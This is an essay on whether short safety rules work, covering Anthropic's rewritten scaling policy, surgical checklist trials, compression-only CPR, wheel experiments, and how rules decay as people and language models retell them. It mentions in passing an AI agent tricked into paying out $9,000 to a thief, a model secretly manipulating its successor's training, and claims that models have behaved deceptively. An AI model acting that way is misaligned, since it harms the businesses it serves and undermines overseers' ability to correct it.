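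If a company alone decides whether a rule's condition has been met, and meeting it would trigger burdensome requirements, the company also has a reason to decide that it hasn't been met. Williams and Freund report that one justification for the rewrite was Anthropic's incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since crossing it would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause. A vague principle creates less of this pressure, because admitting that a model is dangerous doesn't commit the company to any particular action.

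Some of the new commitments are easier to check. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and anyone can see whether it has done so on time. It also publishes specific safety goals and promises to grade its own progress, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of them.

### Situations the instruction does not name

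An instruction written for one situation gives no guidance about a new one. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. The rewritten policy adds a separate category for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, such as a model secretly manipulating the training of its successor.

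Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the most important risks might be ones nobody had thought of. He also considered if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where he thought it might be better to watch for trouble and react. But he expected some of the protections to help beyond the cases that prompted them. A company that secures its model weights because they could help someone make biological weapons also makes them harder to steal for any other purpose.

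*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, proposes filling the gaps afterwards by having developers imagine what they would have written in 2020, perhaps "pause if an AI system behaves deceptively", and act as if they had written it. The post argues that models have now done such things, or come close, so companies should pause. Commitments made this way are much less persuasive, because people who choose the trigger today already know whether it has been met, and a sceptic can always reply that he would have chosen a different one.

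A broader principle can cover a new situation, but people may not know what it requires. The preamble to ACM/IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* (not the code that McNamara and colleagues tested) warns that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty", and that details without aspirations can become legalistic. Anthropic has moved towards broader wording for future models. It now considers fixed lists of protections "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. This is closer to a standard than a rule, and it can apply to a danger that nobody listed in advance. However, Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

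## Following a rule without knowing the theory behind it

People can follow a rule without knowing why it exists. If the second premise of the argument for short rules is true, they will also get most of the rule's protection. Hospitals have tested a similar idea on more than 200,000 surgical patients.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, and researchers turned them into a 19-item checklist. The operating team confirms the items aloud during three pauses.

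"Sign in" comes before the anaesthetic. A nurse and an anaesthetist, at minimum, confirm that the patient has verified his identity, the operation and its site, and has consented to surgery. They check that the site is marked and that a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, is on the patient and working. They also ask about allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding.

At "time out", just before the first cut, everyone in the room introduces themselves by name and role, then confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise anything that worries them about the operation. The team also confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past 60 minutes or doesn't need them. "Sign out", before the patient leaves the room, covers the count of needles, sponges and instruments, the labels on any specimens, problems with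 equipment and concerns about the patient's recovery.

None of the items comes with a reason. Some, such as counting sponges, hardly need one. The reason for the 60-minute limit is less obvious, but a nurse can apply the limit with a clock even if she doesn't know how quickly the drug reaches the tissue and wears off.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from large public ones in Toronto and London to a rural one in Tanzania. Between October 2007 and September 2008 they followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died or had another major complication in hospital fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths alone fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop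 that could be due to chance. In the other four, they fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

The researchers also recorded whether each patient received all of six basic safety measures, such as an airway check, timely antibiotics and a sponge count. If the checklist worked mainly by making teams carry out these measures, complications should have fallen most where teams improved most.

| Hospital | Country's income | All six measures, before → after | Complications, before → after |
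|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | High | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | High | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | High | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | Low or middle | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | Low or middle | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | Low or middle | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | Low or middle | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

The figures don't fit that pattern well. Hospital 5 had by far the largest fall in complications, although no patient there received all six measures in either period. It did improve greatly on some of them. The share of patients who got their antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Timely antibiotics alone may therefore explain much of the fall in complications there. With hospital 5 excluded, the overall complication rate fell from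 about 10% to 7%.

The result at Hospital 1 is harder to explain. Its teams were already carrying out all six measures for 94% of patients, and that rate did not improve, yet complications fell by two-fifths. The introductions and briefings may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held them during the study. Another possibility is the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is watching them. Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but staff could know about the study even when no collector was there.

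### No clear benefit in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared patients' outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after each adopted one. The study covered 109,341 procedures in a three-month period before adoption and 106,370 in a three-month period after it. Most of the hospitals used a Canadian version of the checklist.

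Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

The checklist may still have had a modest benefit. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher odds, which makes a halving of deaths very unlikely. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths among the patients in the second period, which would be well worth a few minutes' talk before each operation.

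Weak study design could explain some of the gap between the two studies. Both compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, with no control group, so other changes could have affected either result. The Ontario study included nearly every hospital in the province, which is an advantage because when thousands of hospitals adopt a checklist, some will improve by luck, and those are more likely to publish. But Urbach and colleagues took their data on complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than a trained person's review of patients' charts, though deaths are harder to miscount. The records even show a large rise in complications after day surgery once the checklists arrived, which introductions and sponge counts seem unlikely to have caused.

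The patients also differed. In Ontario, one operation in five was on an eye, and 61% of patients went home on the day of surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study. Few such patients die, with or without a checklist. However, deaths did not fall significantly among riskier patients either. The death rate for emergency operations went from 4.51% to 4.12%.

A more promising explanation is that Ontario's hospitals gave better care to begin with, which left fewer mistakes for a reminder to prevent. In the earlier study, all four of the richer hospitals already used pulse oximeters routinely and gave antibiotics in the operating room as standard, while only one of the other four gave antibiotics this way. Ontario's hospitals were probably more like the richer group.

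Finally, teams may not have actually used the list. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but a designated coordinator, often a nurse, usually judged whether the team had completed it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health that was sceptical of such self-reported figures. Industrial workers tick boxes for checks they haven't made, and there is no reason to expect surgeons to behave differently.

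Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. A team racing to save a bleeding patient is more likely to leave the form unfinished, and Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection, rather than the checklist itself, probably explains much of the difference.

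Some supporters of the checklist rejected the Ontario result in a reply published by Longwoods. They objected to how the study was done and worried that it would harm patients. One of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals adopt the list, so they were not neutral.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies and reaches the conclusion in its title. One of those studies, of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries, found no clear relationship between how countries used checklists and how many patients died. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13 studies from 2009 to 2021, none of them a randomised trial. On the favourable side, *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links a Brazilian checklist for heart surgery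 with 62% lower mortality, and cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23% and an Italian one in which they fell by 27% at 90 days but not at 30.

Some of these papers misreport the eight-hospital study. The Brazilian paper reports that a Boston group achieved a 47% reduction in a "randomized" study. It apparently means this study, which was not randomised. The review of 25 studies gives hospital 7's results as England's, though Haynes and colleagues list that hospital among those in poorer countries, so a reader who relied on the review would think the checklist had achieved a significant improvement in London.

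Surgeons and anaesthetists know the theory behind most of the items, so these studies mainly test whether a short prompt helps people who already understand the hazard. They are weaker evidence about people who don't understand it.

### Why "a simple checklist did it" is too simple

A programme in Michigan, led by Peter Pronovost, aimed to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that deliver drugs and fluids to intensive-care patients. According to The Incidental Economist's blog post *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, a drop of about 82%. A catheter-day is one day on which one patient has a catheter in place.

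The post suggests that Pronovost's work led Ontario to require surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues instead credit the WHO study with the rapid spread of such lists. If the post is right, success in keeping catheters clean became a reason to give surgical teams a different list. The two lists address different hazards, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the other does. The Michigan figure also reflects everything the programme did, so it can't be used to work out how much of the improvement came from a checklist.

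Along with the checklist, each hospital in the eight-hospital study had a local project leader, management support and a full-time data collector. Before introducing the checklist, the project leaders learned where their own hospitals were falling short. Staff then received lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the main researchers sent a video, held a teleconference with each local team and visited every site.

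Staff at three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 56% to 83%. The checklist prompted the move to the operating room, but a nurse reading "antibiotics within 60 minutes" aloud could not have made that change on her own, because someone had to reorganise the work to make the rule easy to follow.

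A hospital that only downloads the list gets none of this help. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals did get some, through a special intervention or educational programme, but the province required no formal team training and each hospital introduced the list in its own way. Urbach and colleagues write that, apart from the WHO study, the studies that found a large effect either combined the list with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checks, from before the operation until the patient went home.

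The checklist's designers seem to have reached a similar view. Several of them, including Haynes, later helped run a voluntary programme for hospitals in South Carolina. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes the programme as having twelve parts and explains that surgical teams need to change their behaviour to use the checklist well. Each hospital formed a leadership team that included clinicians and executives.

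The list may still have helped by giving the training something definite to teach and the managers something definite to ask about. But "a simple checklist did it" leaves out most of what the hospitals did, and a manager who believes it will fund only the list, the cheapest part of the programme, and expect the full result.

### Resuscitation without the breaths

A short version can also help because it leaves something out. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) keeps blood moving when a person's heart has stopped. In full CPR, the rescuer alternates between pushing on the chest and breathing into the patient's mouth. Compression-only CPR drops the breaths, so a bystander only has to call for help and push hard and fast on the middle of the chest. This is easier to remember and avoids mouth-to-mouth contact with a stranger.

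Hands-only CPR can work because an adult's blood still contains oxygen for the first few minutes after the heart stops suddenly, and the urgent task is to get that blood to the brain. It works less well when the heart stopped from lack of oxygen, as happens in drowning, choking and many cardiac arrests in children, because chest compressions then circulate blood with little oxygen left in it.

A less effective treatment could still save more people if bystanders used it more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5% of patients survive without help from a bystander, 10% with full CPR and 9% with compressions alone. If bystanders attempt full CPR on 30 patients in every 100, an average of 6.5 of the 100 survive. If they help 45 in every 100 because they no longer have to give breaths, 6.8 survive. Compressions alone save more people once bystanders use them on more than 37.5 patients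 in every 100.

Drowned patients most need the rescue breaths that the short version of CPR leaves out. Suppose compressions alone raise their survival only from 5% to 6%, while full CPR still raises it to 10%. If 30 of 100 patients receive full CPR and the rest receive none, an average of 6.5 survive. With the short version, only six would survive even if every bystander used it.

A bystander can avoid this mistake without understanding blood oxygen if she learns one more sentence, "if the person has drowned or is a child, give breaths as well", and knows how to give them. Learning that sentence teaches her some of the rule's limits without the reasons for them, and takes much less time than learning physiology.

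### A better wheel without a better theory

Doctors and bystanders can rely on a rule that experts wrote, but an experiment in Lille, France, published in 2019, tested whether people could improve a technique that nobody involved understood. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, and each person had five attempts. Everyone after the first could see the previous person's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had gone.

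Two things determine how quickly the wheel finishes. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is off to one side. After their attempts, participants predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth, with a maximum of about 154. Scores on the prediction test stayed at about four and a half out of ten, so the participants seem to have kept what worked without learning why.

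In a second set of chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Many theories were irrelevant, and many others covered only one of the two factors. People who inherited a theory about one factor tended to understand that factor better and the other one worse, partly because they tried a narrower range of arrangements. So adding a rationale to a rule doesn't always help, and an incomplete rationale may stop people from noticing what it omits.

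Critics soon challenged the prediction test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of them, points out that each question offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Participants who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often could have lost many points for reasons unrelated to their understanding of the wheel. The critics, based in Lyon, rebuilt the apparatus and wrote longer tests without that option. In their version, participants' understanding improved along with the wheel.

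In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to wheel speed, but people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. The theories also improved over the first four people in each chain. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing finished ones. That seems right, and it makes the flat scores in Lille poor evidence that nobody was learning. But the correlation between good theories and fast wheels doesn't establish that the theories made the wheels faster, since building a fast wheel could also teach someone why it is fast.

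Olivier Morin, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noted that the original participants avoided arrangements of the weights that made both acceleration and speed worse. They were therefore not moving the weights at random, and Morin argued that they had some understanding, though it was imperfect.

A newer experiment avoids the problem of measuring understanding by giving some participants a task with no underlying theory to learn. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, ran two rounds with 450 people each. Derex had also led the Lille experiment. Some participants worked with a digital wheel. Others saw only four sliders and did not know that these followed the wheel's physics. For a third group, the computer had assigned a random payment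 to each combination of slider settings, so no theory could have predicted which combinations would pay well.

Payments rose along the chains even in the random group, by about 1.3 pence per person in the first round and 1.0 in the second. People could repeat combinations that paid well or keep looking for others. But participants earned about 11 pence more on average in the first round, and 4 in the second, when there was a pattern to find. The 11 pence figure is inflated because the evenly balanced settings that people tend to try first happened to pay well. The second round removed that advantage. Seeing an actual wheel made no difference to how much people earned.

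This is better evidence than the original that people can improve a technique without understanding it. But it also shows that reasoning about causes helped most at the beginning, when people had few earlier results to copy.

### When a rule works without its theory

In all the wheel experiments, people learned the result of every attempt within moments. People following safety rules rarely get such quick feedback. Suppose a step in an operation prevents one death in every 1,000 patients. A surgeon who drops the step has about a 90% chance of getting through her next 100 operations without an extra death. Her experience would suggest the step was a waste of time, and a colleague who copied her would draw the same conclusion. Even with more than 200,000 operations to study, Urbach and colleagues could not tell whether the checklist saved lives.

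Staff can get quick feedback by tracking whether each step was done properly instead of how many patients died. They can spot a missing sponge or a late antibiotic the same day, and a hospital can count how often each occurs. In the eight-hospital study, project leaders had such figures for their own hospitals before they introduced the checklist. A nurse who discovers a missing sponge by counting has a reason to keep counting, even if she never sees the infection that this prevented.

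A rule followed without its theory also works only while conditions stay much as they were when it was written. The wheel and track never changed during the Lille experiment, so an arrangement that was fast for one person was fast for the next. If a hospital switched to an antibiotic that had to be given earlier, a nurse who knew only the 60-minute limit would still follow it correctly, and the patient would lose some of the protection.

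People can prepare for some changes by learning where a rule applies. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2022) gives the example of a technique for gutting fish that works only for certain species. Demonstrating it on one fish after another would take too long, but a teacher can say that it works for all flatfish. The learner then knows to use it on a flounder and not to assume it works on a salmon, without knowing any fish anatomy. This only prepares the learner for differences the teacher knows about. For a new kind of fish, someone has to understand why the technique works or be willing to experiment.

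Someone who follows a rule without knowing the theory behind it needs help from someone who does know it when the rule doesn't fit. The surgical checklist allows the team to skip antibiotics if they are "not indicated", and a nurse can rely on that exception because a surgeon and an anaesthetist are in the room. A bystander at a swimming pool can get similar help if an emergency operator stays on the phone and tells her to give breaths.

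The retailer's developer has less to rely on when she sets up her AI agent. Her company may replace the underlying model or give the agent a new tool within months. An agent that could leak customer records may run for a long time without doing so, so its good behaviour wouldn't show her that it is safe. She also has no expert with her when she connects it to the mailbox. Whoever gives her a rule should therefore also tell her which changes should make her stop and ask.

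## How a rule changes as people pass it on

A developer may never read the document that a safety rule came from. She might hear the rule from a colleague who saw it on a slide, written by someone who had read it in a blog post. The fourth premise of the argument for short rules is that the rule still means the same thing when it reaches her.

Psychologists study this kind of spread with transmission chains. One person reads a text and writes a version of it for a second person, who writes a version of that for a third, as in the game of telephone. Because the researchers keep every version, they can see when each piece of the original disappeared. Safety rules rarely leave such a record, but the "Rule of Two" for AI agents has left a series of published restatements.

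### A medical study in ten words

The last version in a chain can differ from the original because people make mistakes that carry through to later versions, and because a shorter version has room for less detail. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They used 16 abstracts from *New England Journal of Medicine* papers on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition.

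Paid online workers cut each abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000. Other workers cut that version to 500, and the chain continued through 250 and 125 to 64 characters, or roughly ten words. Each abstract went through eight of these chains. For comparison, some workers shortened the original abstract directly to each length. A direct summary is as short as the matching chain summary but contains no mistakes carried over from earlier summaries, so any difference between them comes from the retelling.

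Retelling damaged the most important facts the most. At a given length, chain summaries were less likely than direct ones to convey the study's conclusion correctly. The paper gives this gap as about 25 percentage points in its introduction and more than 15 in its results. The details that survived were often minor. Of the facts that the ten-word chain summaries captured fully, 29% were about who took part in the study and only 4% were conclusions, compared with 14% and 13% in direct summaries of the same length.

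One abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but that the association reversed once the researchers allowed for smoking and other factors. In one chain of retellings, a worker mistyped 173,141 women as 173,131, which was harmless. But the point about coffee became harder to follow with each retelling, until the last version contradicted the study. Safety advice often depends on a similar qualification. Someone who hears "compressions alone are enough" without the part about drowning misses the advice that a drowned patient needs.

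Key phrases lasted better than facts in a chain of retellings. As the chain went on, a surviving phrase became more likely to survive the next retelling, while a fact became less likely to. The word "coffee" might well reach the last reader even if the finding about coffee did not. Similarly, people could remember a safety rule's name but forget the conditions under which the rule applies.

When workers started from the best of the eight summaries at the previous length, they preserved most kinds of fact about as well as, or better than, people who worked from the abstract, but they preserved the conclusion less well. Abstracts are full of jargon, so a good summary is easier to work from. This is a reason to have a careful expert write the first short version of a rule.

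Workers who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts than low scorers when they summarised the original abstract. Within the chains, the difference was not significant, perhaps because even a knowledgeable reader can't restore a fact that someone has already removed. In the later steps, summaries that kept more of the original key phrases lost less of their content than equally good summaries that paraphrased them.

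The workers were paid strangers with no stake in the result, and they were summarising findings, not instructions. A nurse passing on a rule about drug doses would probably take more care. But the workers had explicit orders to convey the most important information and knew that somebody would check their work, while most people who mention a rule to a colleague have no such orders or checks.

### How fear spreads along a chain

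In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier studied messages about risks as people passed them along. The messages gradually lost their content, but participants influenced one another, so their sense of risk spread and became stronger.

*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* describes how people tend to pass on whatever fits their first impression of a risk and leave out the rest. The next person receives a more one-sided message, and the group may develop a stronger version of its initial view even if the original information pointed the other way. By the same process, a group that starts relaxed about a hazard could become more relaxed.

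Sending people the original facts again may not undo this. In a chain experiment on subjects that included nuclear power and food additives, a second look at the initial information failed to reduce people's bias. Those who knew more about the subject were less affected. If the same is true of safety rules, a reminder email may not correct an exaggerated version, and a company would do better to show staff the full rule before they hear an exaggerated one.

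### The arithmetic of lost qualifiers

Small omissions add up quickly as people pass a rule on. Suppose a retailer lets its AI agent issue a refund without approval if the refund is under $50, it goes back to the card that paid, it is the customer's first that month, and the warehouse has received the goods. Each of these four conditions is a qualifier, a phrase that limits when the rule applies.

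Suppose a rule has four qualifiers, and each person who passes it on keeps each qualifier with probability 0.8, independently of the others. After five retellings, any one qualifier remains with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and all four remain with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If everyone instead reads one summary made directly from the source, all four remain with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

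| | After five retellings | In one summary from the source |
|---|---|---|
| A given qualifier survives | 33% | 80% |
| All four survive | 1% | 41% |
| None survives | 20% | 0.2% |
| Average number that survive | 1.3 | 3.2 |

Each person in this chain keeps four qualifiers out of five, so nobody is especially careless. The chain would preserve as many qualifiers as the single summary only if each person kept each qualifier about 96% of the time.

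This calculation assumes that each qualifier is lost independently, but people often drop several at once by leaving out the sentence that contains them. If the four qualifiers always survived or disappeared together, the full rule would survive five retellings 33% of the time instead of 1%. All four qualifiers would be lost the other 67% of the time, compared with 20% when the losses are independent.

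The chance that a condition survives is also unlikely to stay at 0.8. In the experiment by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, facts became less likely to survive as the text got shorter. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that somebody in a real company may look up the original and put a lost condition back.

The effect of losing a qualifier depends on whether the rule is a ban or a permission. Bans such as the sterile cockpit rule and "don't deploy on Fridays" forbid too much when they lose an exception. The refund rule is a permission, so losing a condition makes it allow too much. If people shorten it to "the agent can issue refunds", a thief can get the money sent to a different card. An author who expects people to shorten a rule could therefore write it as a ban with exceptions, such as "a person approves every refund, except...". If the exceptions are lost, staff will waste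 time on approvals, but a person will still review the thief's request.

### Which versions people repeat

The calculation treats all qualifiers as equally easy to lose, but people repeat some versions of a rule more readily than others. Their choices tend to make an idea simpler, more noticeable, or more useful, or make it seem more useful.

A simpler version of a rule is easier to remember and explain. "The agent can do small refunds" is much easier to pass on than four conditions, and the person repeating it doesn't need to know why the card matters. The trade magazine that reduced the sterile cockpit rule to one sentence made this kind of change.

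A salient version of a rule grabs attention, often by frightening people. If a thief tricks another shop's agent into paying out $9,000, developers who hear the story may start telling each other "never let AI touch money", which is more striking than the original rule because it reminds them of the theft. A shop that adopted this version would stop its agent from issuing small refunds, even though the agent had been handling them safely.

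Changes that make a rule more useful are mostly good. If a developer adds "and log the reason for the refund", her colleagues may copy her because the log helps them when a customer complains. But a version can be useful to the person who repeats it and bad for the company. A support manager with a long queue has a reason to leave out the condition about the original card, because customers with expired cards take up a lot of her staff's time.

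A version of a rule can also spread because it seems more useful than it is. "Follow this rule and nobody can trick your agent" sounds better than "this rule limits one kind of refund fraud", but a developer who believes the first version may skip other precautions. Such promises last longest where people get little quick feedback on whether a rule works, as with AI agents.

The evidence for these four directions is mostly examples and general reasoning. They don't predict how a particular rule will change, because they can conflict. For example, simplicity made the refund rule too permissive, while salience turned it into a ban. Some changes are random, as when someone types $500 instead of $50. Someone writing a rule can still use the list before publishing it, by asking what people would do if they followed the simplest or most frightening version.

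### Language models as retellers

Language models can now do much of this retelling. A developer can ask one to summarise a long safety guide, paste the summary into the company's documentation, and have another model turn that page into a checklist.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A model might turn a result about a study's participants into a claim about people in general, change "reduced" to "reduces", or turn a finding into advice. For example, a summary might recommend a therapy when the researchers had reported only that patients benefited from it, and so create a rule that no expert wrote.

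Of 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. ChatGPT-4o included one in 65 of its summaries of those abstracts, and in 80 when the prompt also told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models overall, that instruction also made broad conclusions more common, which is worrying because a careful user would add it. Summaries by three of Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, so using a language model does not inevitably cause the problem.

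For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts wrote for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

Not every case in these figures would mislead a reader, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change to the present tense as a broader conclusion even when the evidence might have justified it. The figures may also be out of date, since testing finished in March 2025 and developers now use much newer models.

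Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether more recent models keep a sentence's level of certainty when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report mentions lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the model's paraphrase presents it as the cause. The researchers used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. When they asked for a plain paraphrase of a scientific sentence, the five main models changed its level of certainty in 38% to 64% of cases.

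Most of the models raised the certainty of sentences about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often on radiology reports. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the largest GPT model did no better than the smallest.

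Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. With radiology reports, the changes kept accumulating, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing doubt, which gave the models more to remove. A safety rule with many qualifiers like "usually" and "unless" may be vulnerable to the same kind of drift.

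An instruction to preserve certainty helped, but less than the averages suggest. Together with two other instructions, it made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40% of the sentences still changed in certainty. These errors cancel out only when averaged across summaries, which doesn't help a developer who relies on a single one.

Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its wording is, may also help. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the lowest setting, but Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made the changes in certainty more common. Although the two studies measured different things, a low temperature is not a dependable safeguard until someone explains the conflict.

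Belem and colleagues used another language model to judge certainty because they needed far more judgements than people could provide. That model's ratings matched the average human opinion better than a typical person's ratings did. This is a modest standard, since the 129 people in the check often disagreed.

### A hundred retellings by one model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and asked it to share the important parts with another AI agent. The next copy of the model received only that message and the same request, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the chain 100 times.

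On average, about nine of the article's 26 details survived to the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. The article's two hedges, one of them a councilman's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", usually disappeared almost immediately. By the end, the text was about 50 words long. A single summary of that length would also have left out many details, so repetition doesn't explain all of the loss.

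Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 retellings by the models, all ten had moved towards the middle, the tentative ones becoming more assertive and the confident ones less so. Their assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start and ended close to 4.4. These texts made claims and did not give instructions, but a similar change to a safety rule could do harm in either case. "Usually ask first" might become a strict rule that people follow when they shouldn't, while "never do this" might become advice they feel free to ignore.

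Another text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data and recommended none of them. By the end of the chains, only about one of the three views remained on average, and words like "ensure" and "prioritize" had become nearly three times as common, so a balanced discussion had started to sound like guidance. Readers might not notice the change, because people who read the chains' final texts found them more polished and credible than the originals, even though they remembered fewer facts from them.

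### Notes written from notes

If a chain of models loses information, the cause could be that each message is short or that each one summarises another summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the AI agents had to discover. Someone who knew a game's rules could state them in 300 characters, and agents given such a statement nearly always did well.

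In the main experiment, each chain had eight agents, and each agent played one game. It then wrote a note of up to 300 characters for the next agent, using only its own game and the note it had received. After eight games, most chains did about as well as a single agent that remembered everything had done after four.

Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of all the earlier games, still with a limit of 300 characters per note. On the ten games where each model had lost the most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for another strong OpenAI model, and about 40% for a weaker model. An agent that received the complete record did about as well as one that had played every game, so handing the game to a new agent did no harm in itself. For the stronger models, then, most of the harm came from summarising summaries. This fits the experiment with medical abstracts,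 where direct summaries also did better.

Better instructions did little to make up for not having the record. Liu asked one model to revise the old note instead of writing a new one, and to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but neither instruction made much difference. Longer notes did help, probably because they had room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain.

A correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 87% to 89% of the time, somewhat better than the invented figure of 80%. If nobody restored lost facts, even at 89% one fact would survive five handovers only 56% of the time, and four independent facts would all survive about 10% of the time.

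Liu worked alone, used artificial games and has not released the code, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The agents also had to work out the rules as they went along, whereas an expert who writes a safety rule has already worked it out. The result may therefore apply more to how practitioners learn from incidents. For example, an agent's odd behaviour might make sense only when someone compares four separate incidents. If each shift summarises the previous shift's summary, the early incidents may drop out of the record before anyone can see the pattern.

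### Should experts shorten the rule themselves?

*You Have About Five Words*, a 2019 essay, argues that experts should choose the short version of their message themselves. It draws on the experience of the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Careful articles in the movement had turned into slogans that people then misread, such as "EA is Talent Constrained".

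The essay claims that the more people have to act together, the fewer words they can all be expected to know. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day can exchange about 4.3 million words a year. Ten people might read the same couple of books, and a thousand might read the same blog post. For several thousand people, the limit is about five words. If the expert doesn't choose those words, the message will be "compressed for you" as people repeat whichever version is easiest to pass on.

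The essay opens with a warning that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced". Its author later guessed that the true limit was between two and seven words, reasoning that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. One reader asked whether 100,000 people would then get a single word, and pointed out that millions have read the Harry Potter books.

Large organisations are a more serious objection to the five-word limit. Walmart's employees, about two million of them, coordinate on far more than five words, and so do members of religions who recite long texts together every week. But these organisations put a lot of effort into teaching people. A new cashier may remember only a slogan from the welcome speech, yet she learns to run the till because someone stands next to her and corrects her. The five-word limit is more believable as a description of what happens without that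 effort.

Airlines make that effort with pilots, which is one reason a four-paragraph regulation can work in a cockpit. The retailer's developer has no instructor from the company that made her model, and nobody tests her on its safety guide. A limit of a few words may be roughly right for her, even though the numbers behind it are invented.

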